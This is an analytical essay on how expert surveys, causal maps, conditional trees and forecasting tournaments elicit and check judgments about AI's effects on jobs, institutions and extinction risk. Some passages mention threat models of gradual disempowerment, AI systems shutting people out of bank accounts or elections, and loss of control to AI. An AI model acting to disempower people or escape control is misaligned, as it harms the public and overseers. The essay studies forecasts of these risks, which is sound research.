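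The warning about gradual change comes from the essays. In Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026), Anderson says the central risk the experts describe is a slow transfer of decisions to machines, "not a single catastrophic AI event". She says this transfer makes it harder for people to question what has happened or "even notice what has changed". This resembles the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, but no published multiple-choice question measured how many respondents agreed with the warning.

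Two of the contributors disagree about what adapting to AI would mean. Adam Thierer, a technology policy expert, expects AI to bring great benefits and people to show again that they can "rise to new challenges". Alf Rehn, a professor of innovation at the University of Southern Denmark, fears a kind of resilience that "looks like stability but is actually surrender".

Thierer and Rehn could both be right that people will cope. If an official stops worrying about a machine's decisions because the office runs smoothly, Thierer could call that a successful adaptation, while Rehn would see it as the way control is lost. Thierer's evidence that people have adapted before doesn't rule out Rehn's view, but that view is hard to refute because Rehn expects everything to look calm. A better test would be to switch the system off for a day and see whether the officials can still do the work.

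Their disagreement also makes the question about satisfaction hard to interpret. Anderson and Rainie note that many essay writers expected people to accept AI's influence passively. A writer who expected this could forecast widespread satisfaction and consider it bad news.

### What the essays add

Essays can explain how a change might happen. In the 2023 report, Paul Jones, a retired professor of information science, compares Google with the CD-ROM databases of the 1990s. People once learned to write careful search queries, and now they mostly accept the results they get. They can still change the settings, but they don't. If he is right, the correct answer to the 2023 question could be yes, because designers had left people easily in control, even though people had stopped using that control.

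Downes describes a different mechanism, in which shoppers make the final choice but sellers' AI systems decide which products and prices they see. Researchers could study both mechanisms by measuring, for example, how often people override a default or how many options a system hides.

An essay can also show where an indicator would fail. Nigel Cameron, a technology policy specialist, predicts in the 2026 report that governments will keep lowering the retirement age as AI removes jobs, so that employment levels stay relatively high. A panel that forecast only unemployment could miss the change.

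Some essays name harms that nobody had asked about. Paul Saffo, a forecaster in Silicon Valley, expects people to lose solitude because they'll always have an AI to talk to. A scale of deaths and dollars, like the one in the MIT-led study, can't measure that loss, and whether it is a harm depends on what a person values. In 2018 Judith Donath, then at Harvard, predicted that by 2030 people would consider a "bot confidant" essential to their well-being, and that sellers and politicians would use such companions to influence them. In May 2026 the Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social interactions with AI language models. That falls far short of what she predicted for 2030, but she had identified something worth measuring eight years earlier.

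### From essays to themes

The reports give few counts of how many essays support each theme, which makes their summaries hard to check. Anderson and Rainie write that the "vast majority" of respondents called for a highly coordinated "resilience infrastructure". None of the published multiple-choice questions asked about one, so the claim must rest on the written replies. Of the 386 respondents, 251 wrote replies, so at most 65 percent could have called for it in writing. The more than 160 people who wrote detailed essays make up about 41 percent of respondents.

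Editors can also give a theme more or less weight than respondents did. In 2018, 63 percent thought most people would be better off, but the main table of themes listed five concerns, three solutions and no benefits. The benefits appeared only in the surrounding text. In 2026 the editors put two people in the chapter on human agency whose views don't fit a summary that plays down a single catastrophe. David Krueger thinks reducing the risk of extinction should override all other priorities, and Mikhail Samin expects that "people stop existing".

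Press reports narrow the themes further. GovTech's *Elon University Research Warns Greatest AI Risk Is 'Superstupidity'* presents "superstupidity" as the report's main warning, but the word comes from one essay, in which the futurist Roger Spitz uses it for people's dependence on systems they don't understand.

Rainie partly answers the suspicion that the organisers find only what they look for. He says their questions were about individual resilience, and he was surprised when the writers insisted on changing institutions instead. But the essay question also asked how societies might respond and what would strengthen "human and systems resilience", so the writers did not have to go far beyond it.

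The writers also chose to take part, and many of them work on the problem they describe. Krueger runs a non-profit that helps society confront AI's risks, another contributor campaigns for a universal basic income, and Jerome Glenn, who wrote about international agreements on AGI, directs the Millennium Project. As with the MIT-led panel, people who think AI will change little had less reason to reply. The essay question made this imbalance worse, since it asked sceptics in a single sentence to explain their view but asked everyone else a series of questions about how to adapt.

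Language models may make the essays more alike. Of the 197 writers who answered a question about using them, 26 percent had used one to help with their essay. The organisers also used language models to suggest themes, though they say they made every decision themselves. They could check the themes by having two people sort the published essays independently, without seeing the chapter headings, and reporting how many essays each person put under each theme and how often the two agreed.

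### Starting from a list

Pew took another approach in 2024, when it surveyed AI experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Researchers listed the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024 and emailed those who lived in the United States, of whom 1,013 completed the survey. Pew also surveyed 5,410 American adults.

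| View (percent) | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56 | 17 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39 | 64 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37 | 57 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70 | 66 |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57 | 55 |

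Most of the experts were optimistic about AI's effect on the country as a whole, but only about one in ten expected it to be good for elections, and few expected it to be good for news. People can therefore be optimistic about AI and still worry about institutions. This pattern is visible because the experts were asked about each area separately, and a single choice between better and worse would have hidden it.

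Researchers who sample from a defined list, known as a sampling frame, know whom they asked and can compare those who replied with those who didn't, but the list doesn't make the replies representative. McClain and colleagues left the experts' answers unweighted because nobody has reliable figures on who AI experts are, and they say the results describe only the people who responded.

The results depend heavily on who was surveyed. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure of 56 percent implies that women were about a quarter of the sample, since 0.74 × 63 + 0.26 × 36 ≈ 56. If half the experts had been women, and men's and women's views were unchanged, the figure would have been about 50 percent. Views also differed by employer. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that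 companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent at private companies.

Of the members of Pew's public panel who were asked, 91 percent answered, but Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) puts the response rate at 3 percent after counting everyone who had earlier declined to join the panel or dropped out. Karger and colleagues' survey of economists had the same 3 percent rate. Pew's public results are more trustworthy than this rate suggests because Pew recruits from random home addresses and can weight the answers to known figures for the whole population.

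Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts at length, which gave it some of the explanations that a canvassing collects. The conferences it drew experts from covered social science and ethics as well as engineering, but a historian of the civil service would rarely present at one. Elon invites people more loosely, so it can reach sociologists, philosophers and political scientists whom a list of AI conferences leaves out.

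## Can elicitation capture experts' causal reasoning as well as their numbers?

Two economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues both forecast that the richest tenth of US households would hold 72 percent of the country's wealth in 2030. One thought that wealth distribution depends mostly on policy, and that rapid AI progress made a lasting fall in inequality more likely because redistribution feels cheaper when the economy is growing. The other expected rapid progress to create "winner takes most" platforms and concentrate wealth sharply at the top.

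Such differences matter most when someone has to choose a policy. Suppose two economists both expect the US labour share to be 50 percent in 2035. One thinks AI will replace workers throughout the economy, and so wants to slow its adoption. The other thinks only a few large firms will use AI well, pull ahead of their rivals and keep the gains as profit, and so wants to help small firms adopt it faster. A minister who saw only the two forecasts would think the economists agreed.

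### Coding the written reasons

The simplest way to learn how experts reason is to ask them to write down their reasons and then count the causes they mention. Karger and colleagues did this for four of their main outcomes, including growth and labour force participation. A language model extracted a list of drivers, the causes that respondents thought would move the outcome, from the written reasons. Researchers then read the reasons themselves, looked for inconsistencies and adjusted the list. A second language model tagged each mention of a driver, and the researchers compared how often different groups mentioned each one. For the questions on policy, people did a partial review first, then used language models to confirm and extend it.

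Economists mostly attributed modest growth to slow diffusion, while superforecasters relied mainly on historical growth trends. AI policy professionals mentioned an investment bubble more often than the other groups did. On wealth, economists most often cited the shift of income from labour to capital, followed by redistribution and tax policy.

Counting how often respondents cite each driver can hide whether they think it raises or lowers the outcome. Some respondents expected demography to lower labour-force participation, because the population is ageing and immigration is falling. Others expected it to raise participation, because more women and older people would work. A few thought AI might lengthen lives so much that retirement would become unaffordable. A single "demography" tag would cover all of them, so each tag needs to record the direction of the effect too. Counting also gives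 a driver mentioned in passing the same weight as one that decided the forecast.

Researchers can check a model's tags against a person's. Suppose both read 100 explanations and look for slow diffusion. Both find it in 45, neither finds it in 35, and each finds it in 10 where the other doesn't. They agree on 80 percent, but two coders who each tagged 55 explanations at random would agree on about 50.5 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved. Here it is (80 − 50.5)/(100 − 50.5), or about 0.6. That is decent agreement, but a weak basis for claiming that one profession mentions a driver slightly more often than another.

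### Drawing the causes

To make a cognitive map, an expert lists the factors that matter and draws an arrow from each cause to its effect, with a plus sign if the effect rises with the cause and a minus sign if it falls. In 1976 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a book of such maps, some of which researchers had drawn from records of policymakers' debates. In 1986 the engineer Bart Kosko proposed the fuzzy cognitive map, in which each arrow also has a strength between −1 and 1, so that a computer can calculate how the whole system would change.

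In this invented map, each factor has a value between −1 and 1, where 0 is today's level. AI substitution is how far machines do work that people used to do. Political responsiveness is how far governments act on what citizens want.

| Cause | Effect | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AI substitution | Workers' bargaining power | −0.5 |
| Workers' bargaining power | Political responsiveness | +0.4 |
| Political responsiveness | Workers' bargaining power | +0.6 |
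| Political responsiveness | AI substitution | −0.5 |
| AI substitution | Political responsiveness | +0.5 or −0.5 |

Experts could reasonably disagree about the sign of the last arrow. One economist in the survey found it hard to imagine a functioning democracy without mass support for redistribution if AI advanced and far fewer people worked, which suggests a plus sign. Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that states will need their citizens less, would choose a minus sign.

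Suppose that falling costs also push AI substitution up to 0.8 at every step, and that the other two factors start at 0. To update the map, multiply each factor's current value by the weight on its arrow, and add up the results at the arrow's end. With the plus sign, bargaining power after the first update is −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4 and responsiveness is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In the second update, the three values become:

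- AI substitution: 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6
- Bargaining power: −0.5 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.16
- Responsiveness: 0.4 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24

The next table compares the two signs. Values that would go beyond −1 or 1 stop there.

| Update | Substitution (plus) | Bargaining power (plus) | Responsiveness (plus) | Substitution (minus) | Bargaining power (minus) | Responsiveness (minus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
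| Start | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.16 | 0.24 | 1.00 | −0.64 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.68 | −0.16 | 0.24 | 1.00 | −0.84 | −0.76 |

With the plus sign, governments respond to the disruption, and workers lose only a little bargaining power. With the minus sign, each loss makes the next one worse, until substitution reaches 1, bargaining power −1 and responsiveness −0.9. Both start with the same loss of bargaining power, so near-term forecasts of bargaining power wouldn't distinguish the two experts.

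The values are only rough guides. Steps don't correspond to years, and −0.4 is neither a percentage nor a probability. A map of this kind can show that an outcome depends on one disputed arrow, but not how likely the outcome is.

### Probabilities for every combination

Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, do give probabilities. They also consist of factors and arrows, but the expert supplies the probability of each factor for every combination of its direct causes. If a fall in the labour share below 50 percent has three direct causes in the network (widespread AI substitution, weaker unions and a few dominant firms), the expert has to judge its probability in eight cases, from none of the causes being present to all three.

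| Direct causes | Probabilities needed if each cause has two levels | If each has three levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |

At one minute per answer, the 1,024 probabilities would take about 17 hours. An organiser can reduce the work by limiting the number of arrows. A network of ten yes-or-no factors needs at most 40 probabilities if none has more than two direct causes.

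Another shortcut, called noisy-OR, needs only one probability per cause. Suppose the expert thinks that AI substitution alone would have a 40 percent chance of pushing the labour share below 50 percent, weaker unions alone 30 percent, and dominant firms alone 20 percent. If all three are present, the chance that none of them does so is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34 percent, so the chance of the fall is about 66 percent. The shortcut assumes that each cause works separately. It would mislead if AI substitution lowered the labour share mainly where unions were already weak, which many economists would find plausible.

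### Which events would change an expert's mind?

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried a simpler kind of network on AI risk. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each first gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. They then proposed earlier events, each at least 10 percent likely, that would greatly change that probability, and gave the new probability if the event happened. Most interviews followed one path of growing danger through three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Interviewees learned the method in about ten minutes.

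The researchers turned the proposals into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used their answers, along with judgments from colleagues standing in for the experts, to shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 experts each answered a few chosen at random.

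The researchers scored each question by how much uncertainty about extinction its answer would be expected to remove. A high-scoring question therefore concerns an event that could plausibly happen and would substantially change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent and would raise it to 50 percent after some event that is 25 percent likely. To be consistent, the forecaster must put the chance at 10 percent if the event does not happen. A standard measure of uncertainty for a yes-or-no question is entropy, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a yes. It is 0.72 at 20 percent, 1 at 50 percent and 0.47 at 10 percent. The uncertainty expected to remain is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.47 ≈ 0.60, so the answer would be expected to remove about 17 percent of the original uncertainty. A question about an event that would raise the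 forecast to 90 percent but has only a 1 percent chance of happening would be expected to remove about 2 percent.

These were the superforecasters' average scores for the three best questions from the interviews and the best of ten popular questions from forecasting sites:

| Question | Uncertainty removed (percent) |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response, by 2050? | 6.34 |
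| Will AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, elections, housing or jobs by 2030? | 3.55 |
| Will revenue from deep learning pass a set level by 2030? | 1.68 |
| Best question from a forecasting site (on success in aligning very advanced AI) | 0.28 |

Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as those popular on forecasting sites. But people on these sites often choose questions because they are interesting in themselves, and few would choose them as warnings of extinction. The superforecasters who gave the scores had also taken part in the quick round that decided which interview questions survived. That round was not very reliable. As a check, McCaslin and colleagues had included one random question from those that both the experts and the superforecasters ranked in the bottom half, and the experts later ranked it second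 among the questions for 2030. Even the best question would reduce the superforecasters' uncertainty by only about 6 percent.

The question about people shut out of accounts and elections is the closest to a diffuse risk. It covers, for example, AI systems that keep 5 percent of a country's adult citizens from voting in a national election, or freeze the assets of 1 percent of its population for more than a year. Both groups ranked it first among the questions for 2030. On average, such an event would multiply the superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction by 13.4, from 0.25 percent to roughly 3 percent, and the experts' estimate by 1.9, from 16.8 percent to roughly 32 percent. One respondent's strong opinion raised the question's score, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against giving the rankings much weight because there were so few respondents.

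Superforecasters generally preferred questions about concrete harms, while experts also valued questions about whether developers had aligned advanced AI. The Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a similar split between its sceptical and worried participants. The two groups would therefore want to watch for different events. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lists four of the most informative questions next to the final question on extinction, so anyone can now forecast them.

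The trees record what experts would treat as evidence, which need not be a cause. McCaslin and colleagues did not limit the links to causes or ask whether they were causal. If a government banned AI systems from freezing bank accounts, this warning sign might disappear while the danger remained. A conditional tree is therefore useful for deciding what to monitor but much less useful for choosing a policy.

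Separate scores for each question are also not enough to build the tree. To find out how four leading questions combine, the researchers had to ask the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of yes and no answers. They did not ask the experts to do this, because it was so laborious.

### A map of disputed assumptions

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project mapped assumptions further back in the argument. Its 2022 summary report, by Sam Clarke, David Manheim and five colleagues, builds on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements about AI safety. The project drew on published debates and conversations with experts, and linked the disputed claims in software that can also take probabilities.

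The map starts with the analogies and general beliefs people bring to the subject, then covers the possible routes to highly capable AI, the speed of progress, whether trained systems will develop goals of their own, and how far safety research could help. It ends with ways people could lose control of AI. A reader who doubts the conclusion can follow the arrows back to the assumption that led to it. This could have helped the sceptical and worried participants in the Institute's adversarial collaboration, who disagreed largely about what counts as evidence.

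The project's map is a synthesis by its researchers. It shows what people disagree about, but not each expert's own model or how many experts hold each view.

### Objections and replies

Merging several experts' maps can produce one that none of them believes. If one expert gives the disputed arrow in the invented map a weight of +0.5 and another gives it −0.5, the average is 0, which removes the arrow. The merged map then settles with responsiveness at about −0.24, a moderate decline, although one expert expects a rise and the other a near collapse. The best solution is to run each expert's map separately and report how many lead to each outcome. Merging is easier to defend when experts know different parts of the problem, because an engineer can supply arrows that a political scientist left out.

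People also have to agree on what the factors are. The forum post *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people who disagree often see the world in different terms, so asking them all the same conditional questions may miss the difference. In the conditional trees study, experts proposed their own events, but everyone then judged the same short list. Organisers could show an expert a rough model and ask for corrections, since the post argues that correcting a flawed model is much easier than building one. However, the expert may anchor on the rough model.

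More basically, the reasons people give may not be the ones that produced their forecasts. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently gave wrong explanations of their own choices. An expert might pick 2.5 percent growth because it is close to the past average, and only then think of slow diffusion as a reason. Karger and colleagues also offered $500 prizes for the best rationales, which may reward a persuasive story more than an honest "I stayed near the baseline".

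Organisers can test whether a stated reason shaped a forecast by asking the expert to forecast again under a different assumption. If an economist says slow AI adoption is holding growth at 2.5 percent, organisers can ask what growth would be if firms adopted AI twice as fast. If the answer is still 2.5 percent, slow adoption probably did not determine the original forecast. The reason can still be useful, because a minister can check whether adoption is slow.

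Bayesian networks can't represent feedback loops directly, because their arrows may never lead back to where they started. In the invented map, responsiveness affects bargaining power, which affects responsiveness, and the argument of Kulveit and colleagues consists largely of such loops. The usual solution is to give each factor a date, so that bargaining power in 2030 affects responsiveness in 2035, which affects bargaining power in 2040. This works, but experts have to answer many more questions. If each of three yes-or-no factors depends on all three at the previous date, an expert has to supply 24 probabilities for one step. If the expert thinks that the relationships themselves will change, four steps need 96. Fuzzy cognitive maps handle loops easily, but only because they leave out dates and probabilities.

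### Has anyone done this for gradual disempowerment?

No published study appears to have elicited experts' causal models of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues set out their own causal account, not one elicited from other experts. The conditional trees covered what would change a forecast of extinction, so an expert who expects people to survive but lose influence could not express that view in them.

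A small first study could ask political scientists and historians whether governments become more or less responsive to citizens when they depend less on citizens' work and taxes, how strong the effect is, and which cases support the answer. States that live on oil revenue would be an obvious place to start. If the experts disagreed about whether responsiveness rises or falls, the organisers would know where the forecasts were likely to diverge, even if every panelist gave the same labour share for 2035.

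## How can these judgments be checked before the outcome is known?

Nobody can score a forecast of the US labour share in 2035 until then, and it may never be possible to score a warning that people will gradually lose control of their institutions. Organisers can still check respondents' judgment by looking for contradictions between answers, asking the same question in different words, asking about next year as well as 2040, and comparing old forecasts whose dates have passed with what happened.

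If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but consistent answers can be wrong too. An economist's scenario forecasts may be consistent with each other and still rest on a mistaken idea of what AI will do.

Asking the same question in different ways shows how precisely the answers can be interpreted. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about eight times the median superforecaster's figure. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed the answer format of a question about extinction for members of the public, their median changed by a factor of about 750,000. Experts' answers probably change less with the format, but until somebody tries both formats on them, it is unclear how much of an eightfold difference would remain.

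### Scoring a forecast when the figure arrives

Economist D on the invented panel gave 50, 52 and 54 percent as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the labour share in 2035. The quantile scoring rule multiplies the size of each miss by the quantile if the forecast was too low and by one minus the quantile if it was too high. If the share turns out to be 51 percent, D's penalties are 0.1 × 1, 0.5 × 1 and 0.1 × 3, which add up to 0.9.

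The last row of the table is a mechanical forecast of 53 percent, the figure for 2026, plus or minus four points.

| Forecaster | 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | Penalty if the share is 51 | Penalty if the share is 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36, 44, 50 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| D | 50, 52, 54 | 0.9 | 7.4 |
| E | 47, 54, 58 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| No change | 49, 53, 57 | 1.8 | 7.3 |

If the share is 51, D wins easily and E does worse than a rule that requires no expertise. If it is 46, the lone pessimist A wins and D comes last, because D was so confident in a narrow range. Organisers therefore can't learn much about who forecasts well from a single outcome. They need dozens of questions on different subjects, and they should always include a mechanical rule for comparison.

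### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of this kind on AI began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. From June to October, they made forecasts alone and then in teams, and could earn rewards for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The two groups ended far apart on the chance that AI would cause human extinction, and on the chance that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median AI expert put the second chance at 12 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2 percent. Since neither side had persuaded the other, short-run accuracy looked like a way to decide whom to believe.

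By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that neither group was more accurate overall. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance.

On AI, both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters expected less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities, in percent, that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

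| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Best AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 | 25 |
| Best AI score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four probably happened because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected in 2022, so the evidence is closer to a single observation that favours the experts' view of AI by between two and four to one. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1.

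Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

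Individual participants beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. They did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but not that it beat the one that extends the trend.

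The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run dangers, which is the tournament's most important result for diffuse risks. The people who forecast best to 2025 were about as worried about 2100 as the others.

### Benchmarks overtaken within months

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began only in 2025, but AI systems have already passed several of its forecasts. In April 2026 the best model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's forecast for December.

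The panel also forecast AI performance on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert expected AI to solve 75 percent of the problems in its three easier tiers by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50 percent.

That forecast will be harder to score because the benchmark has changed. Its owner released a major update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If a fifth of the original problems had a wrong answer in the key, a perfect solver would have scored 80 percent on the version the panel was forecasting and 100 percent on the corrected one.

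Small benchmarks have a different weakness, which is that their scores are imprecise. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, matching the panel's forecast for 2030, but that score came from only 15 problems. A model whose true success rate was anywhere from about 15 to 58 percent could plausibly have got it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report added that earlier models had together already solved three of the 15. The forecast was still too low, but ability probably improved less than the rise from one solved problem to five suggests.

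These early results also make the panel look worse than it is, for a reason unrelated to AI. A forecast of the best score by 2030 can prove too low at any time, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030. Suppose a panel makes ten such forecasts, of which five will turn out too low and five too high. At the end of 2026, an observer might find three that were too low and none that were too high, and conclude that the panel always underestimates AI. The fairest early test includes only forecasts whose date has arrived and counts how often the outcome exceeded the forecast's 90th percentile. It doesn't use the 50th percentile because half of all outcomes should exceed a good forecaster's 50th percentile anyway.

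### Did robots displace more jobs than they created?

Pew Research Center (2014) and Elon University canvassed 1,896 respondents on whether AI applications and robots would have "displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025", a date that has now passed. Forty-eight percent said yes and 52 percent said no. Those who said yes expected significant numbers of factory and office workers to be displaced, and many feared mass unemployability and a breakdown of social order.

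US nonfarm payroll employment rose from about 139 million in mid-2014 to roughly 159 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Unemployment fell from about 6 percent to between 4 and 5 percent. The respondents who expected mass joblessness were wrong about the date, at least for the United States.

The question was about jobs that AI and robots displaced or created, which no statistical agency counts. If machines ended 6 million American jobs and created 4 million, while population growth and ordinary economic growth added 22 million, employment would rise by 20 million and the 48 percent would be right. If machines ended 4 million jobs and created 6 million, while everything else added 18 million, employment would rise by the same amount, but the 52 percent would be right. Someone would also have to decide whether a courier who takes orders from an app has a job that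 AI created. The question did not name a country either.

Research on the effects of AI doesn't settle the matter. Murphy and colleagues cite several studies that found small overall effects on employment, and one that found fewer entry-level hires in the occupations most exposed to AI. If the net effect is small, its sign could easily depend on how a researcher classifies a few occupations. The canvassing also covered robots, which had been replacing factory workers for decades. On a common-sense reading, the 52 percent were closer to right, partly because their forecast covered more outcomes. Pew Research Center described the group as expecting a positive or neutral effect, which would include anyone who thought that robots would hardly matter.

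We also can't tell how confident the respondents were. If each was only slightly more sure than not, the group was sensibly uncertain, but if each was sure, half of them were badly wrong. Pew could have asked for three quantile forecasts of the percentage of Americans aged 25 to 54 who would have a job in 2025. That figure was about 77 percent in 2014 and about 81 percent in 2025. The answers wouldn't have shown what effect robots had, but they would have separated people who expected mass joblessness from those who didn't, and anyone could have scored them by January 2026.

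Respondents were also concerned that political and economic institutions are "poorly equipped to handle these hard choices", according to Pew Research Center's list of their reasons. Many people today would say the same, but no data series could show whether this was true in 2014.

### Sixty-year-old forecasts

The oldest large Delphi study of the future, described in Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), included a panel on automation. RAND questioned six panels four times, about two months apart. Of roughly 150 people invited, 82 took part, and about half were RAND staff or consultants. For each development, the researchers worked out the year by which each panelist thought it was as likely as not to have happened.

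Some of the forecasts were very good. The median panelist expected that by 2000 scientists would be able to correct some hereditary defects by modifying genes, and that year French doctors reported the first clear success of gene therapy, in children with a severe immune disorder. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's own review, lists oral contraceptives, artificial organs and automatic translation as other successes. Its list of failures includes a prediction that people would control gravity and the population panel's forecast of 8 billion people in 2100, a number the world passed in 2022. Bauman chose a handful of examples and did not count hits and misses, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from the article.

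Counting the correct forecasts would be difficult anyway. The median panelist expected "reliable weather forecasts" by 1975, and a judge would have to decide what counts as reliable. The median panelist on war put the chance of another major war at 10 percent within ten years and 25 percent within 25 years. If "major" means a world war, none happened, but that would be unsurprising whether the true chance was 2 percent or 25 percent.

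The automation panel ranked 25 developments by expected date. The automation of office work and services, "leading to displacement of 25% of current work force", was fifth. Widespread use of automatic decisions in management and national planning, which is close to what people now fear from AI, was twelfth. Almost all the panelists thought that unemployment from automation was a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheavals. Typists, filing clerks and switchboard operators did lose their work in large numbers, so the panel may have been right about the job losses but wrong about their consequences. Gordon and Helmer argued that their predictions were better than the private guesses about the distant future that planners already relied on, but did not claim that the predictions were reliable.

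Better-documented reviews of other long-range forecasts give mixed results. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 forecasts for the year 2000 and thought they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of them. About 45 percent came true, according to Open Philanthropy, which notes that many were too ambiguous to judge easily. Forecasts of military technology from the 1990s did better, with an average accuracy of 0.76 for 2020, according to *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*. They were significantly more accurate for information technologies than for physical ones. These reviews all concern what engineers could build, so they offer little help in judging forecasts of how far governments would come to depend on the technology.

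### From benchmarks to institutions

Suppose one panelist forecast last year's AI benchmark results well and another forecast them badly. A minister wants to know which panelist to believe about whether AI will make governments less accountable by 2040.

There is a reasonable case for checking panelists' judgment with short-run questions. Kulveit and colleagues' argument starts with machines that can do people's work, so a panelist who keeps underestimating the machines is likely to expect the consequences too late. Short-run questions also weed out careless forecasters, as the public's scores in the 2022 tournament show, and there is hardly any other record of panelists' accuracy. Delphi researchers faced a similar question decades ago, when Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, tried to find out whether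 results from general-knowledge questions were relevant when nobody yet knew the answer.

Forecasters could correct every benchmark forecast without changing their economic forecasts. Economists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave rapid AI progress twice the probability that an earlier group had given it, yet forecast the same economic growth for 2030.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) provides the most direct test, since it scores the same people on their forecasts about benchmarks and about society. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Most were junior AI professionals whom the AI Digest had reached through social media and its newsletter. Half of all respondents expected machines that beat people at every task by 2030.

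| Question | Value shown at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, percent solved | 2 (later 24) | 40 | 40.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), percent solved | 55 (later 71.7) | 88 | 80.9 |
| Cybench (hacking tasks), percent solved | 35 | 62 | 82 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, billion dollars | 4.7 | 16 | 30.4 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem, percent | about 0.4 | 2 | about 0.6 |

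The benchmark medians were mostly close, apart from Cybench. Revenue was nearly twice its forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast. Because these errors go in opposite directions, a minister couldn't correct for them by assuming that everything social will happen faster than experts think. An outdated baseline explains part of the revenue error. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, which is still far too low. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so accuracy over one year again didn't show whose long-run view was better.

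One of the survey's questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. It never got an answer because the company removed the category in April 2025. Questions about institutions are especially likely to have this problem, because an institution can often change how it reports on itself.

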